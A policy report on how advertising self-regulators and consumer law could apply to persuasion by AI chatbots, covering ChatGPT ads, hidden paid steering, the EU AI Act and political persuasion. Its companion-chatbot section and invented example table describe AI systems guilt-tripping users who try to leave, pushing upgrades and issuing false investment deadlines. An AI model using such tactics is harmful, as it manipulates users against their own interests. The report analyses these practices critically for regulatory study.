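# Advertising self-regulation and the enforcement of limits on AI persuasion

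## How advertising codes work and what AI persuasion covers

An advertising code is a written set of rules for advertisements. The industry writes the rules and funds a self-regulatory body to apply them to individual cases. In Britain, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code for advertisements outside television and radio, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides whether a particular advertisement breaks it. In the United States, the National Advertising Division (NAD) reviews whether national advertising claims are truthful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a government agency, backs this up by enforcing the law against deceptive practices. Advertising codes typically require advertisers to tell the truth, hold proof of their factual claims and make their advertisements recognisable as advertisements.

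AI systems such as chatbots can also recommend products, argue for opinions and keep people talking. The advertising industry has enforced limits on paid persuasion for about sixty years, and parts of that experience may apply to these systems.

### Why an industry polices itself

Advertising works only if people believe it, and each false claim makes other companies' true claims a little harder to believe. In the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*, CAP chair James Best writes that advertising nobody trusts is "just noise". Honest companies also lose sales to rivals who exaggerate, so they have an interest in rules that bind everyone. The ASA points out that maintaining the self-regulatory system costs advertisers much less than fighting each other in court.

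The other motive is political. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a world business organisation that publishes an international advertising code, lists among the code's objectives "to minimise the need for detailed governmental and/or inter-governmental legislation" (ICC, 2024). The British industry published its code in 1961, and at about the same time a committee on consumer protection under J. P. Molony rejected the case for an American-style FTC in Britain. According to ASA's own history, the committee made this conclusion depend on "the satisfactory working of the new scheme" and on the Authority's continued independence. In the United States, the industry formed NAD in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation, according to BBB National Programs, the non-profit organisation that now runs it.

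An industry that fears a new law has a good reason to make its own scheme work, but only while that fear lasts. A scheme that merely looked effective might also keep legislators away for quite a while.

### The British system, with and without a contract from the state

ASA's *History of self-regulation* dates Britain's first advertising code to 1925 and the first systematic scrutiny of advertising claims to 1926. Advertisers, agencies and media owners then joined in a single committee in 1961, the forerunner of today's CAP, and an early ASA report noted that all of them agreed to observe its code. The ASA was set up in 1962 to supervise the system in the public interest.

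The ASA Council decides the cases, not the companies that write the rules and pay for the system through a levy on advertising. Two-thirds of the Council's 12 members come from outside the advertising industry.

Print, poster and most online advertising is self-regulated, under a scheme that the industry set up voluntarily and no state regulator commissioned. Television and radio advertising falls under what the ASA calls co-regulation. Legislation had controlled television commercials since they began in 1955, and the ASA took over their regulation in November 2004 under contract from Ofcom, the state communications regulator. The ASA does the daily work, while Ofcom keeps overall legal responsibility, approves major changes to the broadcast code and monitors the arrangement against performance indicators. If a broadcaster defies a ruling, the ASA can refer the matter to Ofcom.

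The two systems differ less than their names suggest, because the non-broadcast system also has the law behind it. Since 1988 the ASA has been able to refer advertisers who persistently mislead and will not cooperate to a statutory backstop, a government regulator with legal powers. This is currently Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law. The main difference is that Ofcom oversees the ASA's handling of broadcast advertising all year round, whereas Trading Standards gets involved only when the ASA refers a case, which it rarely does.

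### The American system and the international code

NAD's founders modeled it on the British system. Three trade associations, representing advertisers, agencies and the advertising business as a whole, joined the Council of Better Business Bureaus to create NAD to investigate and the National Advertising Review Board to hear appeals. The Board hears them in panels of five, as BBB National Programs' *Advertising Self-Regulation* explains.

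NAD at first kept its proceedings private unless an advertiser refused to comply with a final decision. In 1972 the Washington editor of the trade paper *Advertising Age* complained that the secrecy "shields incompetence and non-performance". The Board gave way and published its decisions with the parties named, and NAD's decisions became public too. The American Bar Association's *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States*, which describes these events, credits the change with winning over sceptics at the FTC. The report's overall verdict on the system is favourable, but many of the 59 people in the working group that wrote it use the system regularly, either as lawyers who argue cases before NAD or as companies that bring them. Its account is still useful because it shows that outside critics forced the improvement.

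The two national systems have diverged in where their cases come from and what they cover. The ASA's complaints come overwhelmingly from the public, while most of NAD's cases are now challenges by one company against a competitor, with about a fifth to a quarter arising from NAD's own monitoring. The ASA also rules on harm and offence, whereas NAD rules only on truth and accuracy. BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025) places questions of taste and morality outside NAD's mandate.

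Taking part in a NAD case is voluntary, and a decision against an advertiser is not a finding that it broke any law. But if the advertiser refuses to take part or ignores the outcome, NAD refers the matter to the government, usually the FTC. Under its own legal test, the FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if a false statement or an omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that could affect their choices or actions.

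The ICC code, now in its eleventh edition, supplies much of the vocabulary that advertising codes share, including the rule that advertising should be "legal, decent, honest and truthful". ICAS's *The ICC Publishes New Marketing Code* reports that numerous self-regulatory bodies adopt it as their national standard or align their own rules with it; ICC names the French and Chinese codes as examples. Complaints go to the national bodies. The 2024 edition makes marketers responsible for whatever their algorithms and AI tools produce, and its definition of an influencer includes machine-created avatars. In March 2026 the ICC added guidance on applying the code when companies use AI, as the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reported. These provisions and the guidance concern AI as a tool for making and delivering marketing, and the code settles much less about persuasion by a chatbot in an ordinary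 conversation.

### One misleading advertisement, from publication to correction

Suppose a mattress company advertises online that its mattress cures back pain, but has no trial to support the claim. Under the ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, last revised in May 2026, the case would go through six steps.

1. A reader complains, free of charge, and sends the advertisement with its web link and a screenshot. The complaint must normally arrive within three months of the advertisement's last appearance.
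2. ASA staff check whether the advertisement falls within the code's remit, the set of communications to which the code applies, and whether the likely harm justifies the work. They can stop at a letter of advice, or close the case informally if the company promises to change the wording. Here they open a formal investigation.
3. The company has seven working days to respond. It should already hold documentary evidence for its claim, and it must send full copies of any research it relies on, since abstracts will not usually do.
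4. Staff write a draft recommendation to uphold or reject the complaint. Both sides see it and normally have five working days to comment.
5. The ASA Council decides on the papers, without an oral hearing. It can overrule the staff or ask them to investigate further.
6. The ASA asks the company for an assurance that it will amend or withdraw the advertisement. It usually publishes the ruling within 14 days of the Council's decision and leaves it on its website for five years.

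The ASA's target for a formal case about a misleading claim is 115 working days, or more than five months. It orders an advertisement to be taken down before the ruling only in exceptional circumstances, so a short campaign can easily be over by the time the Council upholds a complaint about it. The ASA may also be unable to act if it neither receives a copy of the advertisement nor finds one. This is a minor problem with posters but could be a serious one with a chatbot answer that a single person saw once.

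In 2001, NAD reviewed its first internet banner ad, for a program called InternetBOOST, according to BBB National Programs' *50 Years of Advertising Industry Self-Regulation*. The banner imitated a Microsoft Windows error message and warned users that their internet connection was "Not Optimized". NAD worried that people would think the warning came from their computer, and the company revised the ad on NAD's recommendation.

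### Disguised advertising, endorsements and material connections

That banner's form was at fault because people could not tell it was an advertisement, regardless of what the program could do for an internet connection. Three terms for such problems come up constantly in the American rules, and all three matter for chatbots.

Native advertising is paid content that resembles the editorial or personal content around it. The FTC guide for businesses gives the example of an article called "10 Must-Haves for a Great Kitchen" in an online lifestyle magazine. A cabinet company paid for the article, most of the pictures show its cabinets, and the layout matches every other article on the site. Readers will assume that a staff writer chose the kitchens, so the article needs a clear label. FTC (2015) explained that knowing something is an advertisement affects how much weight people give it and whether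 they read it at all. Disguising an advertisement is therefore deceptive even when every claim in it is true.

An endorsement is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. It does not need words of praise. An influencer paid by a dress company endorses the dress if she posts a photograph of herself wearing it and tags the brand.

A material connection is a payment, gift or other tie between a recommender and a seller that could change how much weight people give the recommendation. FTC staff give the example of a video review that calls a resort the most luxurious place the reviewer has ever stayed, when the reviewer stayed there for free. The reviewer should tell viewers about the free stay even if the opinion is sincere, because the test concerns how the audience would judge the review if it knew. This would make the test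 easier to apply to AI, since a regulator would not first have to establish what, if anything, a model believes.

### Four kinds of persuasive AI output

In this report, "persuasive AI output" means anything an AI system generates that is likely to change what a person believes, buys or does, or that the system was instructed or trained to generate for that purpose. The definition is deliberately wide and includes much that nobody would want to restrict, such as good advice to see a doctor. The distinctions that matter for borrowing from advertising codes are whose interest the persuasion serves and whether anyone paid for it.

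The most familiar kind of AI persuasion is a labelled advertisement shown with an answer. For example, someone asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy, and a shoe company's message marked "Ad" appears below the reply. This is ordinary advertising, and the ASA and CAP have already committed to applying their codes to advertisements in AI-based products.

In paid steering, the chatbot recommends the shoe in its answer because the manufacturer has paid it to. FTC staff discuss a similar, older case in which a website reviews local restaurants and sells them display advertisements. If the advertisements are plainly advertisements, they need no further disclosure, but if buying one improves the restaurant's review, the review could be deceptive. A chatbot that carries labelled advertisements and also writes recommendations is in the same position as that website, except that its readers cannot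 compare the recommendation they got with the one they would have got without the payment.

Persuasion can also serve the developer. A companion chatbot might plead with a user not to end the conversation, or an assistant might keep suggesting its own paid version. The upgrade pitch resembles a company advertising its own product. The plea to stay is harder to classify because it offers nothing for sale and involves no outside advertiser. According to the ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, the code in Britain currently applies to advertisements for AI assistants, but the ASA cannot comment on what the assistants themselves do.

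Finally, an AI system can persuade on behalf of a user or a campaign. For example, a tenant might ask for a letter to persuade the landlord to make a repair, or a political party might run a chatbot that argues with undecided voters. Someone other than the developer chooses the aim, and the person being persuaded may not know that an AI system is involved. When a business uses AI to write sales copy, existing codes apply as they would if an agency had written it. They mostly don't apply to politics, because the ICC code, NAD's rules and the FTC's jurisdiction all exclude political campaigning.

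One conversation can contain several of these at once, and a rule that fits one of them may miss the others entirely.

### Four questions for every mechanism

A label, an endorsement rule or a published ruling is useful for regulating AI persuasion only to the extent that it serves some function there. Four questions distinguish these functions.

A rule about paid messages covers a shoe advertisement and probably a steered recommendation, but not an AI companion's messages begging the user to stay.

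Advertising self-regulation may struggle to detect paid steering in AI answers, because any single answer may show no sign of it. The Windows lookalike was easier to detect because it was on public display, where anyone could have reported it.

For the mattress company, correction means taking down or rewording one advertisement. Deleting one chatbot answer would achieve almost nothing, so the developer would have to change how the system behaves in every similar conversation, and someone would have to check that the change had worked.

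Deterrence of future misleading claims is the hardest effect to judge from the records that self-regulatory bodies publish. BBB National Programs reports that more than 90% of advertisers cooperate with NAD, which is a good sign about how companies respond once NAD has written to them. The figure doesn't show how many others sold products using misleading claims and never received a letter.

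## What the rules cover: advertisements, AI products and the gap between them

CAP's code lists the kinds of communication it covers and then a long series of exclusions, as CAP's *Remit* guidance explains, but it does not define advertising. The ASA Council makes the final decision in doubtful cases. The lists name newspapers, posters, text messages, paid search results and promotional games, but not chatbot answers, so whether the code covers a chatbot's answer depends on how well the answer fits categories that CAP drew up for other media.

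### Payment, control, audience and country

In many cases, payment determines whether the code applies. It covers any space that a publisher sells to advertisers, such as banners, promoted social media posts and paid search listings, but not unpaid search results. Under CAP's *Scope of the Code*, the ASA is more likely to apply the rules in unclear cases if someone paid for the space. Earning a commission can also make a post an advertisement. The ASA treated a social media post about cushions as one because the poster earned money through an affiliate link, according to Osborne Clarke's *How influencer advertising can make the 'less healthy' food and drink advertising restrictions bite*.

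A paid article counts as an "advertorial" only if the marketer, rather than the publisher, controls its content. The code also covers unpaid claims on a company's own website, app or social media account if they are directly connected with supplying goods or services. CAP's *Remit* advice on companies' own websites explains this connection as an intention to sell. The material doesn't need a price or checkout button, and a useful guide is whether it would influence a consumer's decisions about a transaction. A company blog normally counts as editorial content, but a direct link to buy the product can make a post an advertisement.

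Paid advertisements come under the code if they target people in the UK, wherever the advertiser is based. Prices in sterling, a British telephone number or the use of location targeting suggest that they do. Unpaid material comes under the code only if the company has a UK-registered address or the website's address ends in ".uk". CAP's *Remit* advice on country of origin gives an example that falls outside the code, in which a British consumer sees an advertisement on the Facebook page of an American company with no registered address in the UK.

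The ASA can pass some foreign complaints to its counterparts through the European Advertising Standards Alliance, a network of self-regulatory bodies, but there is no equivalent arrangement for the United States or China. Where none exists, *World-class complaining* commits the ASA only to consider "what action it can" take if the advertisement specifically targets UK consumers. Most leading chatbot developers are American or Chinese. The ASA can therefore deal more easily with a shoe company that buys space in a foreign chatbot than with the chatbot's developer promoting its own subscription.

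### Two extensions of the remit

CAP has widened these boundaries before. Until 2011 the code did not cover most of what companies wrote about their products on their own websites. CAP extended it to this material from 1 March that year, as part of a package that also dealt with sanctions and funding. CAP's *Weaving an untangled web* (2011) reports that by 23 September the ASA had received 5,531 complaints under the new remit, which was 30% of all its complaints in that period and well above its forecasts. People presumably had similar complaints before the change, when the ASA would have had to turn them away, so a low number of complaints about something outside a regulator's remit does not show that people are content with it.

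The extension of September 2025 was much narrower. Many gambling companies that post on social media for British customers are registered abroad, so their unpaid posts fell outside the code, even though the Gambling Commission, which licenses them, already required them to obey it. CAP (2025) therefore extended the code to unpaid online marketing by any company whose licence from a UK public body requires compliance with the code, wherever that company is registered. CAP knew of no other category of advertiser that the change would bring under the code, and it promised a review after three months.

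The new wording does not mention gambling, however. If a British authority ever licensed AI developers and made compliance with the CAP Code a condition of the licence, a foreign developer's unpaid promotions would come within the ASA's remit without further amendment. This seems the most useful precedent in the record for dealing with overseas companies, although the state would have to create the licence first.

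Both extensions changed only where the code applies to marketing, whereas covering a chatbot's ordinary conversation would require applying it to material that is not marketing. CAP's own documents also differ on how far the code should extend. The *Preface* describes the code as filling gaps where the law does not reach, while the general remit guidance says that the ASA "does not simply fill gaps left by statutory regulation" and considers whether self-regulation could deal with a matter effectively.

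### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and described the design in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisements appear for logged-in adults on the free plan or on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not for subscribers to the more expensive plans. People on the free plan can opt out if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI matches advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to advertisements. Someone looking for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks but cannot read the conversations.

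The advertisement appears below the answer, visually separated from it and labelled "Sponsored". OpenAI's central promise is that advertisements do not influence the answers. It also promised not to show advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics, such as health, mental health and politics, or to accounts it believes belong to people under 18.

OpenAI announced pilots of ChatGPT advertisements in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and launched them in the UK on 11 August (Farnham, Mason and Deamer, *Advertising in ChatGPT*, 2026). A week later it announced their launch in 31 European countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). By the end of August the advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October OpenAI put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers,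 and said that over 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, 21 October).

OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that people do not mind the advertisements, but it is poor evidence that the answers are independent, because people would still trust a biased answer if they could not tell it was biased. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot audit whether OpenAI has adjusted its responses to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning.

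OpenAI is also moving advertisements closer to the conversation. In September its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let a user click on an advertisement to chat with an AI agent sponsored by a business. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that OpenAI labels this conversation, keeps it separate from the original one, and is testing the format with selected American advertisers. In October OpenAI confirmed a test of advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is processing a prompt, according to Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*.

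OpenAI's rivals have made different promises. Google already shows advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) describes how, in October, Google extended them to ten more countries, promised clear labels and began placing them alongside follow-up questions in the United States. Google's Gemini chatbot may also get advertisements. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on 5 December that a Google DeepMind job listing reveals plans for advertisements based on users' conversations. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in *Claude Is a Space to Think* in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no advertisements, and that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses or place products in them.

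### Where the advertisement ends and the answer begins

The ASA's promise to regulate advertisements placed in AI products clearly covers the "Sponsored" box under a ChatGPT answer, at least for users in the UK. It does not clearly cover the answer above the box, because the CAP Code applies to advertisements and not to the products they advertise.

This division is sensible for most products. An advertising regulator that also judged cars, diets and insurance policies would need expertise in all of them, and other bodies already regulate those products. But a chatbot, unlike a car, is a product that consists of communication, and some of that communication serves the same purpose as an advertisement. The principle exempts it along with everything else the product does.

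Several kinds of output fall between the ASA's two positions:

- **Unpaid recommendations.** A chatbot that recommends a running shoe on its own assessment resembles editorial content or a natural search listing, both of which the code excludes. This is probably the right result, even when the recommendation is bad.
- **Paid steering.** If the shoe's manufacturer pays a commission on each sale, the code probably does apply, because it covers affiliate marketing "in whatever form this may take". A flat fee for training the model to prefer one brand is harder to place. The manufacturer would not control the wording, as the definition of an advertorial requires, and nobody would have bought an identifiable advertising space.
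- **The developer's own sales pitch.** An assistant that urges a user to upgrade is promoting a service in an app that its developer controls. That looks like marketing in a company's own space. It is also something the product does, and the ASA would have to decide which description prevails. A developer with no registered address in the UK would probably escape either way.
- **Appeals to keep talking.** A companion chatbot's plea to stay lacks the connection with a sale that the code requires.

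Two older exclusions could also put some AI communications outside the rules. One covers correspondence between organisations and their customers about existing relationships, which might describe many messages from a chatbot to a subscriber. The other covers live oral communications, including telephone calls. CAP presumably had human salespeople in mind, but a developer could try to argue that this exclusion also applies to spoken conversations with an AI system.

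The ASA can still reach a product indirectly, through the claims in its advertisements. Its example is an app that claims to calculate a meal's nutritional content from a photograph. The advertiser would need evidence that the app is accurate, so the ASA would end up examining the app's performance. A developer that advertised its chatbot in Britain as free from commercial bias would likewise need proof. The ASA therefore has some power over developers that make promises in their advertising, but none over a developer that steers its users and makes no advertising claims about it.

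If OpenAI brought Sponsored Agents to Britain, they would also test the division between advertisements and AI products. A user reaches an agent by clicking on an advertisement, and a business sponsors the conversation that follows, so there is a good case for treating all of it as advertising. The business would then need evidence for each factual claim the agent made. It could not blame the model for inventing one, because the ASA holds advertisers responsible for machine-generated content, as Stevens & Bolton's *Deepfakes, AI and advertising* (2026) explains.

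### What the law adds

Consumer law depends less on what counts as an advertisement. According to Farnham and colleagues, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits businesses from misleading people by failing to identify their commercial intent. It also bans using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that someone paid for the promotion. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains similar rules. Undisclosed paid steering would probably break these rules regardless of who chose the words or whether the manufacturer paid a commission or a flat fee.

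Farnham and colleagues conclude that the advertiser is ultimately responsible for complying with the Act and the CAP Code, although OpenAI controls how and where the advertisement appears and has its own duty to keep it distinct from the answer. They also point out that CAP warns in its guidance against the label OpenAI uses, "Sponsored", because it is too ambiguous. An advertiser could therefore be held responsible for a label it did not choose.

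The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI, and all of the following conditions must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. This can catch the developer and also a business that builds on the developer's model.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
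3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. It leads someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, interpret these conditions. The developer need not have intended to manipulate anyone, since a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or learn them because they earned approval during training. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the affected people are. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about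 its aims and respects people's autonomy. Under the Act's recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The fifth condition, significant harm, narrows the ban most. A chatbot that secretly favours a brand of running shoe may well deceive its users and change what they buy, but ending up with slightly worse shoes is not a significant harm. The Act's prohibition targets serious cases, whereas advertising codes mostly deal with small, frequent deceptions.

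### Developers' own rules

The most detailed rules on how a chatbot may persuade come from the companies that build them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. The 2025 editions also prohibit it from pursuing revenue or upgrades for OpenAI as a goal. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on emotional reliance, under which the assistant should support people's ties to the wider world even when they see it as a companion.

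Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It permits Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving arguments, or appealing to emotions where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude should not encourage people to engage with it or depend on it more than is good for them, and should give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does or give it a different persona, but they may not have it manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency.

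These rules go well beyond any advertising code because they cover unpaid answers as well as paid ones, but they are weaker in most other respects. Under CAP's rules, an independent council hears complaints from outsiders and publishes its decisions. An AI developer writes its own rules, trains its models to follow them and judges whether they do. A user who thinks a chatbot broke the Model Spec can complain only to OpenAI. The documents may still have some legal force, since a company that publicly promised independent answers while selling influence over them would risk a deception case from the FTC.

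### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer the clearest example of persuasive conduct that no advertising code covers. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in 1,200 farewells, 200 on each of six popular apps, and classified the app's first reply to each goodbye.

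Six tactics recurred: the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, claimed to be hurt, pressed the user with questions, carried on as if nobody had said goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used at least one of these tactics, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none, so companion chatbots do not have to behave this way.

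The researchers also ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion, said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. The manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though probably from a low base, since most people stop writing after an ordinary farewell. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, which is more troubling than the size of the effect. Some of the tactics also made them more inclined to abandon the app. The participants were not long-standing users attached to their companion, and such users might react more strongly or might be used to these replies.

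Under the CAP Code, a chatbot's reproachful goodbye is a feature of the product rather than an advertisement. Consumer law is more likely to cover it. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a decision to continue using a service as a transactional decision, and the Directive prohibits aggressive practices that impair a consumer's freedom of choice through undue influence. It is still unclear whether such a goodbye amounts to undue influence. The AI Act would require significant harm, which a few extra minutes of chat would not normally cause, though months of such pressure on an isolated teenager might.

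### Five outputs under four sets of rules

The outputs below are invented. The CAP column assumes a user in the UK, the AI Act column assumes a user in the EU, and the last column assumes a chatbot whose developer has published rules like those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Output | CAP Code | Consumer law | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Developer's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A box under an answer about jogging: "Sponsored: 20% off Stride trainers" | Covered, as paid space | Allowed if the offer is true and its commercial intent is clear | Not prohibited | OpenAI allows it; Anthropic has promised not to carry it |
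| Inside the answer: "The Stride 4 is your best choice", with an undisclosed commission on sales | Probably covered, as affiliate marketing, and in breach | Probably in breach, for hidden commercial intent | Deceptive, but unlikely to cause significant harm | In breach of promises that answers are independent |
| From the assistant, unprompted: "You'd get better answers on our Plus plan" | Arguable, and probably not covered if the developer has no registered UK address | Allowed if true | Not prohibited | In breach if the model is pursuing sales for the developer |
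| From a companion: "You're going already? I'll be so lonely tonight" | Not covered | Possibly an aggressive practice | Prohibited only if significant harm is likely | In breach |
| From an investment app's chatbot, falsely: "This bond closes tonight. Move your pension now" | Covered if the app's owner has a registered UK address, and in breach | In breach | Probably prohibited | In breach, even if the app's owner instructed it |

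The false deadline is the easiest to condemn. It deceives the user about a fact, rushes a decision they might otherwise have considered properly, and could cost them their retirement savings, so it plausibly meets every condition in Article 5(1)(a). Consumer law also prohibited this familiar sales trick long before chatbots existed.

The commission on the Stride 4 fits advertising rules well, because the legal principle is fairly clear once someone discovers the payment. How the rules apply to the upgrade pitch depends on motive as well as jurisdiction. The same sentence would be helpful if the user had asked how to get longer answers, and a reader of the transcript might not be able to tell whether the developer, OpenAI or another company, had trained the model to sell.

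The only rules that plainly forbid the lonely companion's message are ones that a developer wrote for itself, and they don't apply to a companion app whose developer has published no such rules. An advertising code could cover the message only if coverage depended on a message's effect on the reader rather than on whether it sells something.

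## Political persuasion, which advertising codes mostly leave alone

In Britain, a company must be able to prove what its posters claim, but the CAP Code exempts claims whose principal function is to influence voters in an election or referendum. The exemption depends on the claim, not the advertiser, so a political party selling mugs would still have to describe them truthfully. The ASA Council applies the exemption even when no election has been called.

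### Britain's exemption since 1999

Until 1999 the ASA regulated political posters and press advertisements, but only under part of the code. This included rules on denigration and offence (ASA, *Why we don't cover political ads*) and a rule against portraying public figures adversely without their permission (ASA, *Most political players shun ad standards that big companies sign up to*). In the best-known case, the ASA ruled against the Conservatives' "demon eyes" poster for its portrayal of the Labour leader Tony Blair with glowing red eyes. The rules concerned fairness and taste more than truth, and Marketing Week's *CAP drops political ads from the regulations* (1999) reports that the ASA was powerless to deal with many of the complaints it received about the 1997 election.

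CAP then withdrew altogether, and the reasons it had are still the main arguments against regulating political claims:

- **Speed.** The ASA would probably rule on a complaint after the election was over. Even now, its target of 115 working days far exceeds the 25 working days between the dissolution of Parliament and a general election.
- **Consent.** Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats could not agree to bring political advertising wholly within the code.
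- **Standing.** Rulings for or against a party could damage the system's reputation for independence, and with it the regulation of ordinary advertising.
- **Free speech.** The ASA thinks it inappropriate to intervene in material that forms part of the democratic process. A law firm's note, *Commons says regulating political advertising would inhibit freedom of expression and democracy*, also discusses this objection.

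Nobody has filled the gap since. The Neill Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended that the parties draw up a code of best practice with the advertising industry, but they have not done so. In 2003 the Electoral Commission consulted on the matter and concluded that the ASA should not regulate political advertising, but it set up no code of its own. The ASA received more than 350 complaints over the 2016 referendum on EU membership that it could not consider. It says in *Why we don't regulate political ads* that somebody should regulate political advertising, but that a body funded mainly by advertisers should not lead the work. The Advertising Association, which represents the British industry, points out that the ASA gets its authority and funding from business, not from the parties.

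On television and radio, by contrast, the Communications Act 2003 bans political advertising, including campaigns to change legislation, and gives parties free airtime instead.

Some of CAP's reasons for leaving political advertising alone are weaker for a chatbot than for a poster. A ruling after polling day comes too late for a poster, but it could still matter for a model, which may be in use at the next election. A code for AI developers would also need the consent of the developers, not the political parties. Whichever body judged complaints would still risk damaging its reputation.

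### Political speech in American law

American courts protect political speech far more strongly than advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, which leaves the FTC free to act against deceptive advertisements. Under the same ruling, the government can restrict even truthful advertising if it has a substantial interest and its rule goes no further than necessary.

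A law that restricts political speech because of its content must normally pass a much harder test, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly drawn rule, and few laws pass it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the leading opinion refused to treat false statements as a general exception to the First Amendment. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates, partly because a complaint might not be resolved before the election. CAP had seen much the same problem in 1997. Federal law also forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' advertisements.

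The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so AI developers could agree on a code for political persuasion and pay someone to apply it. Backing that code with a law would be harder, because a government agency that punished a chatbot's false political claims would probably face the same constitutional challenge that Ohio faced.

### Transparency by law in the European Union

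The EU has tried to regulate political advertising without judging its content. Its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires every political advertisement to carry a label and link to a transparency notice. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026), the notice names the sponsor and whoever controls or pays for the advertisement, and states the amounts spent, whether the money is public or private, and whether it comes from inside the EU.

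The regulation also limits targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if the person supplied the data and explicitly consented to this use. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before an election.

The two largest sellers of online advertising responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024. Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU from 6 October 2025. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cites "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty as the reasons. Politicians can still publish unpaid posts on Meta's platforms.

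Who gained from the withdrawal is disputed. Who Targets Me, a group that campaigns for transparent political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that it helped the far right. German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of the spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. By the Saxony-Anhalt election of September 2026, every party's spending was effectively zero. These figures show which parties lost the use of online advertising, but not how many votes it had been winning them, which may have been few. The journalist Ingo Dachwitz writes in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026) that the campaigns in eastern Germany seemed more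 varied without the advertisements but depended more on social media algorithms, which reward populism.

The platforms' own bans have also let political advertisements through. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) examined the Hungarian election of April 2026, in which one Facebook page ran 121 paid advertisements for five AI-generated political videos. Meta recognised all 121 as political and kept removing them, but the page's operators republished the same videos under new advertisement numbers, in 96% of cases by the following day, and so stayed on the platform for 50 days. Google removed none of the 15 advertisements that monitors reported to it.

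The European Commission opened a public repository for the notices in October 2026 as a voluntary pilot. In November it met with interested parties to review how the regulation was working.

Its definition of political advertising includes messages that a political actor produces in-house, so it plausibly covers a party's own campaign chatbot. It probably doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant that favours one side when a user asks about tax, unless someone designed the assistant to influence votes. Where a transparency notice is required, it would show voters who paid for the chatbot, but not whether its arguments were sound.

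### How far chatbots move political opinions

The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with a control group that no model had tried to persuade. The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

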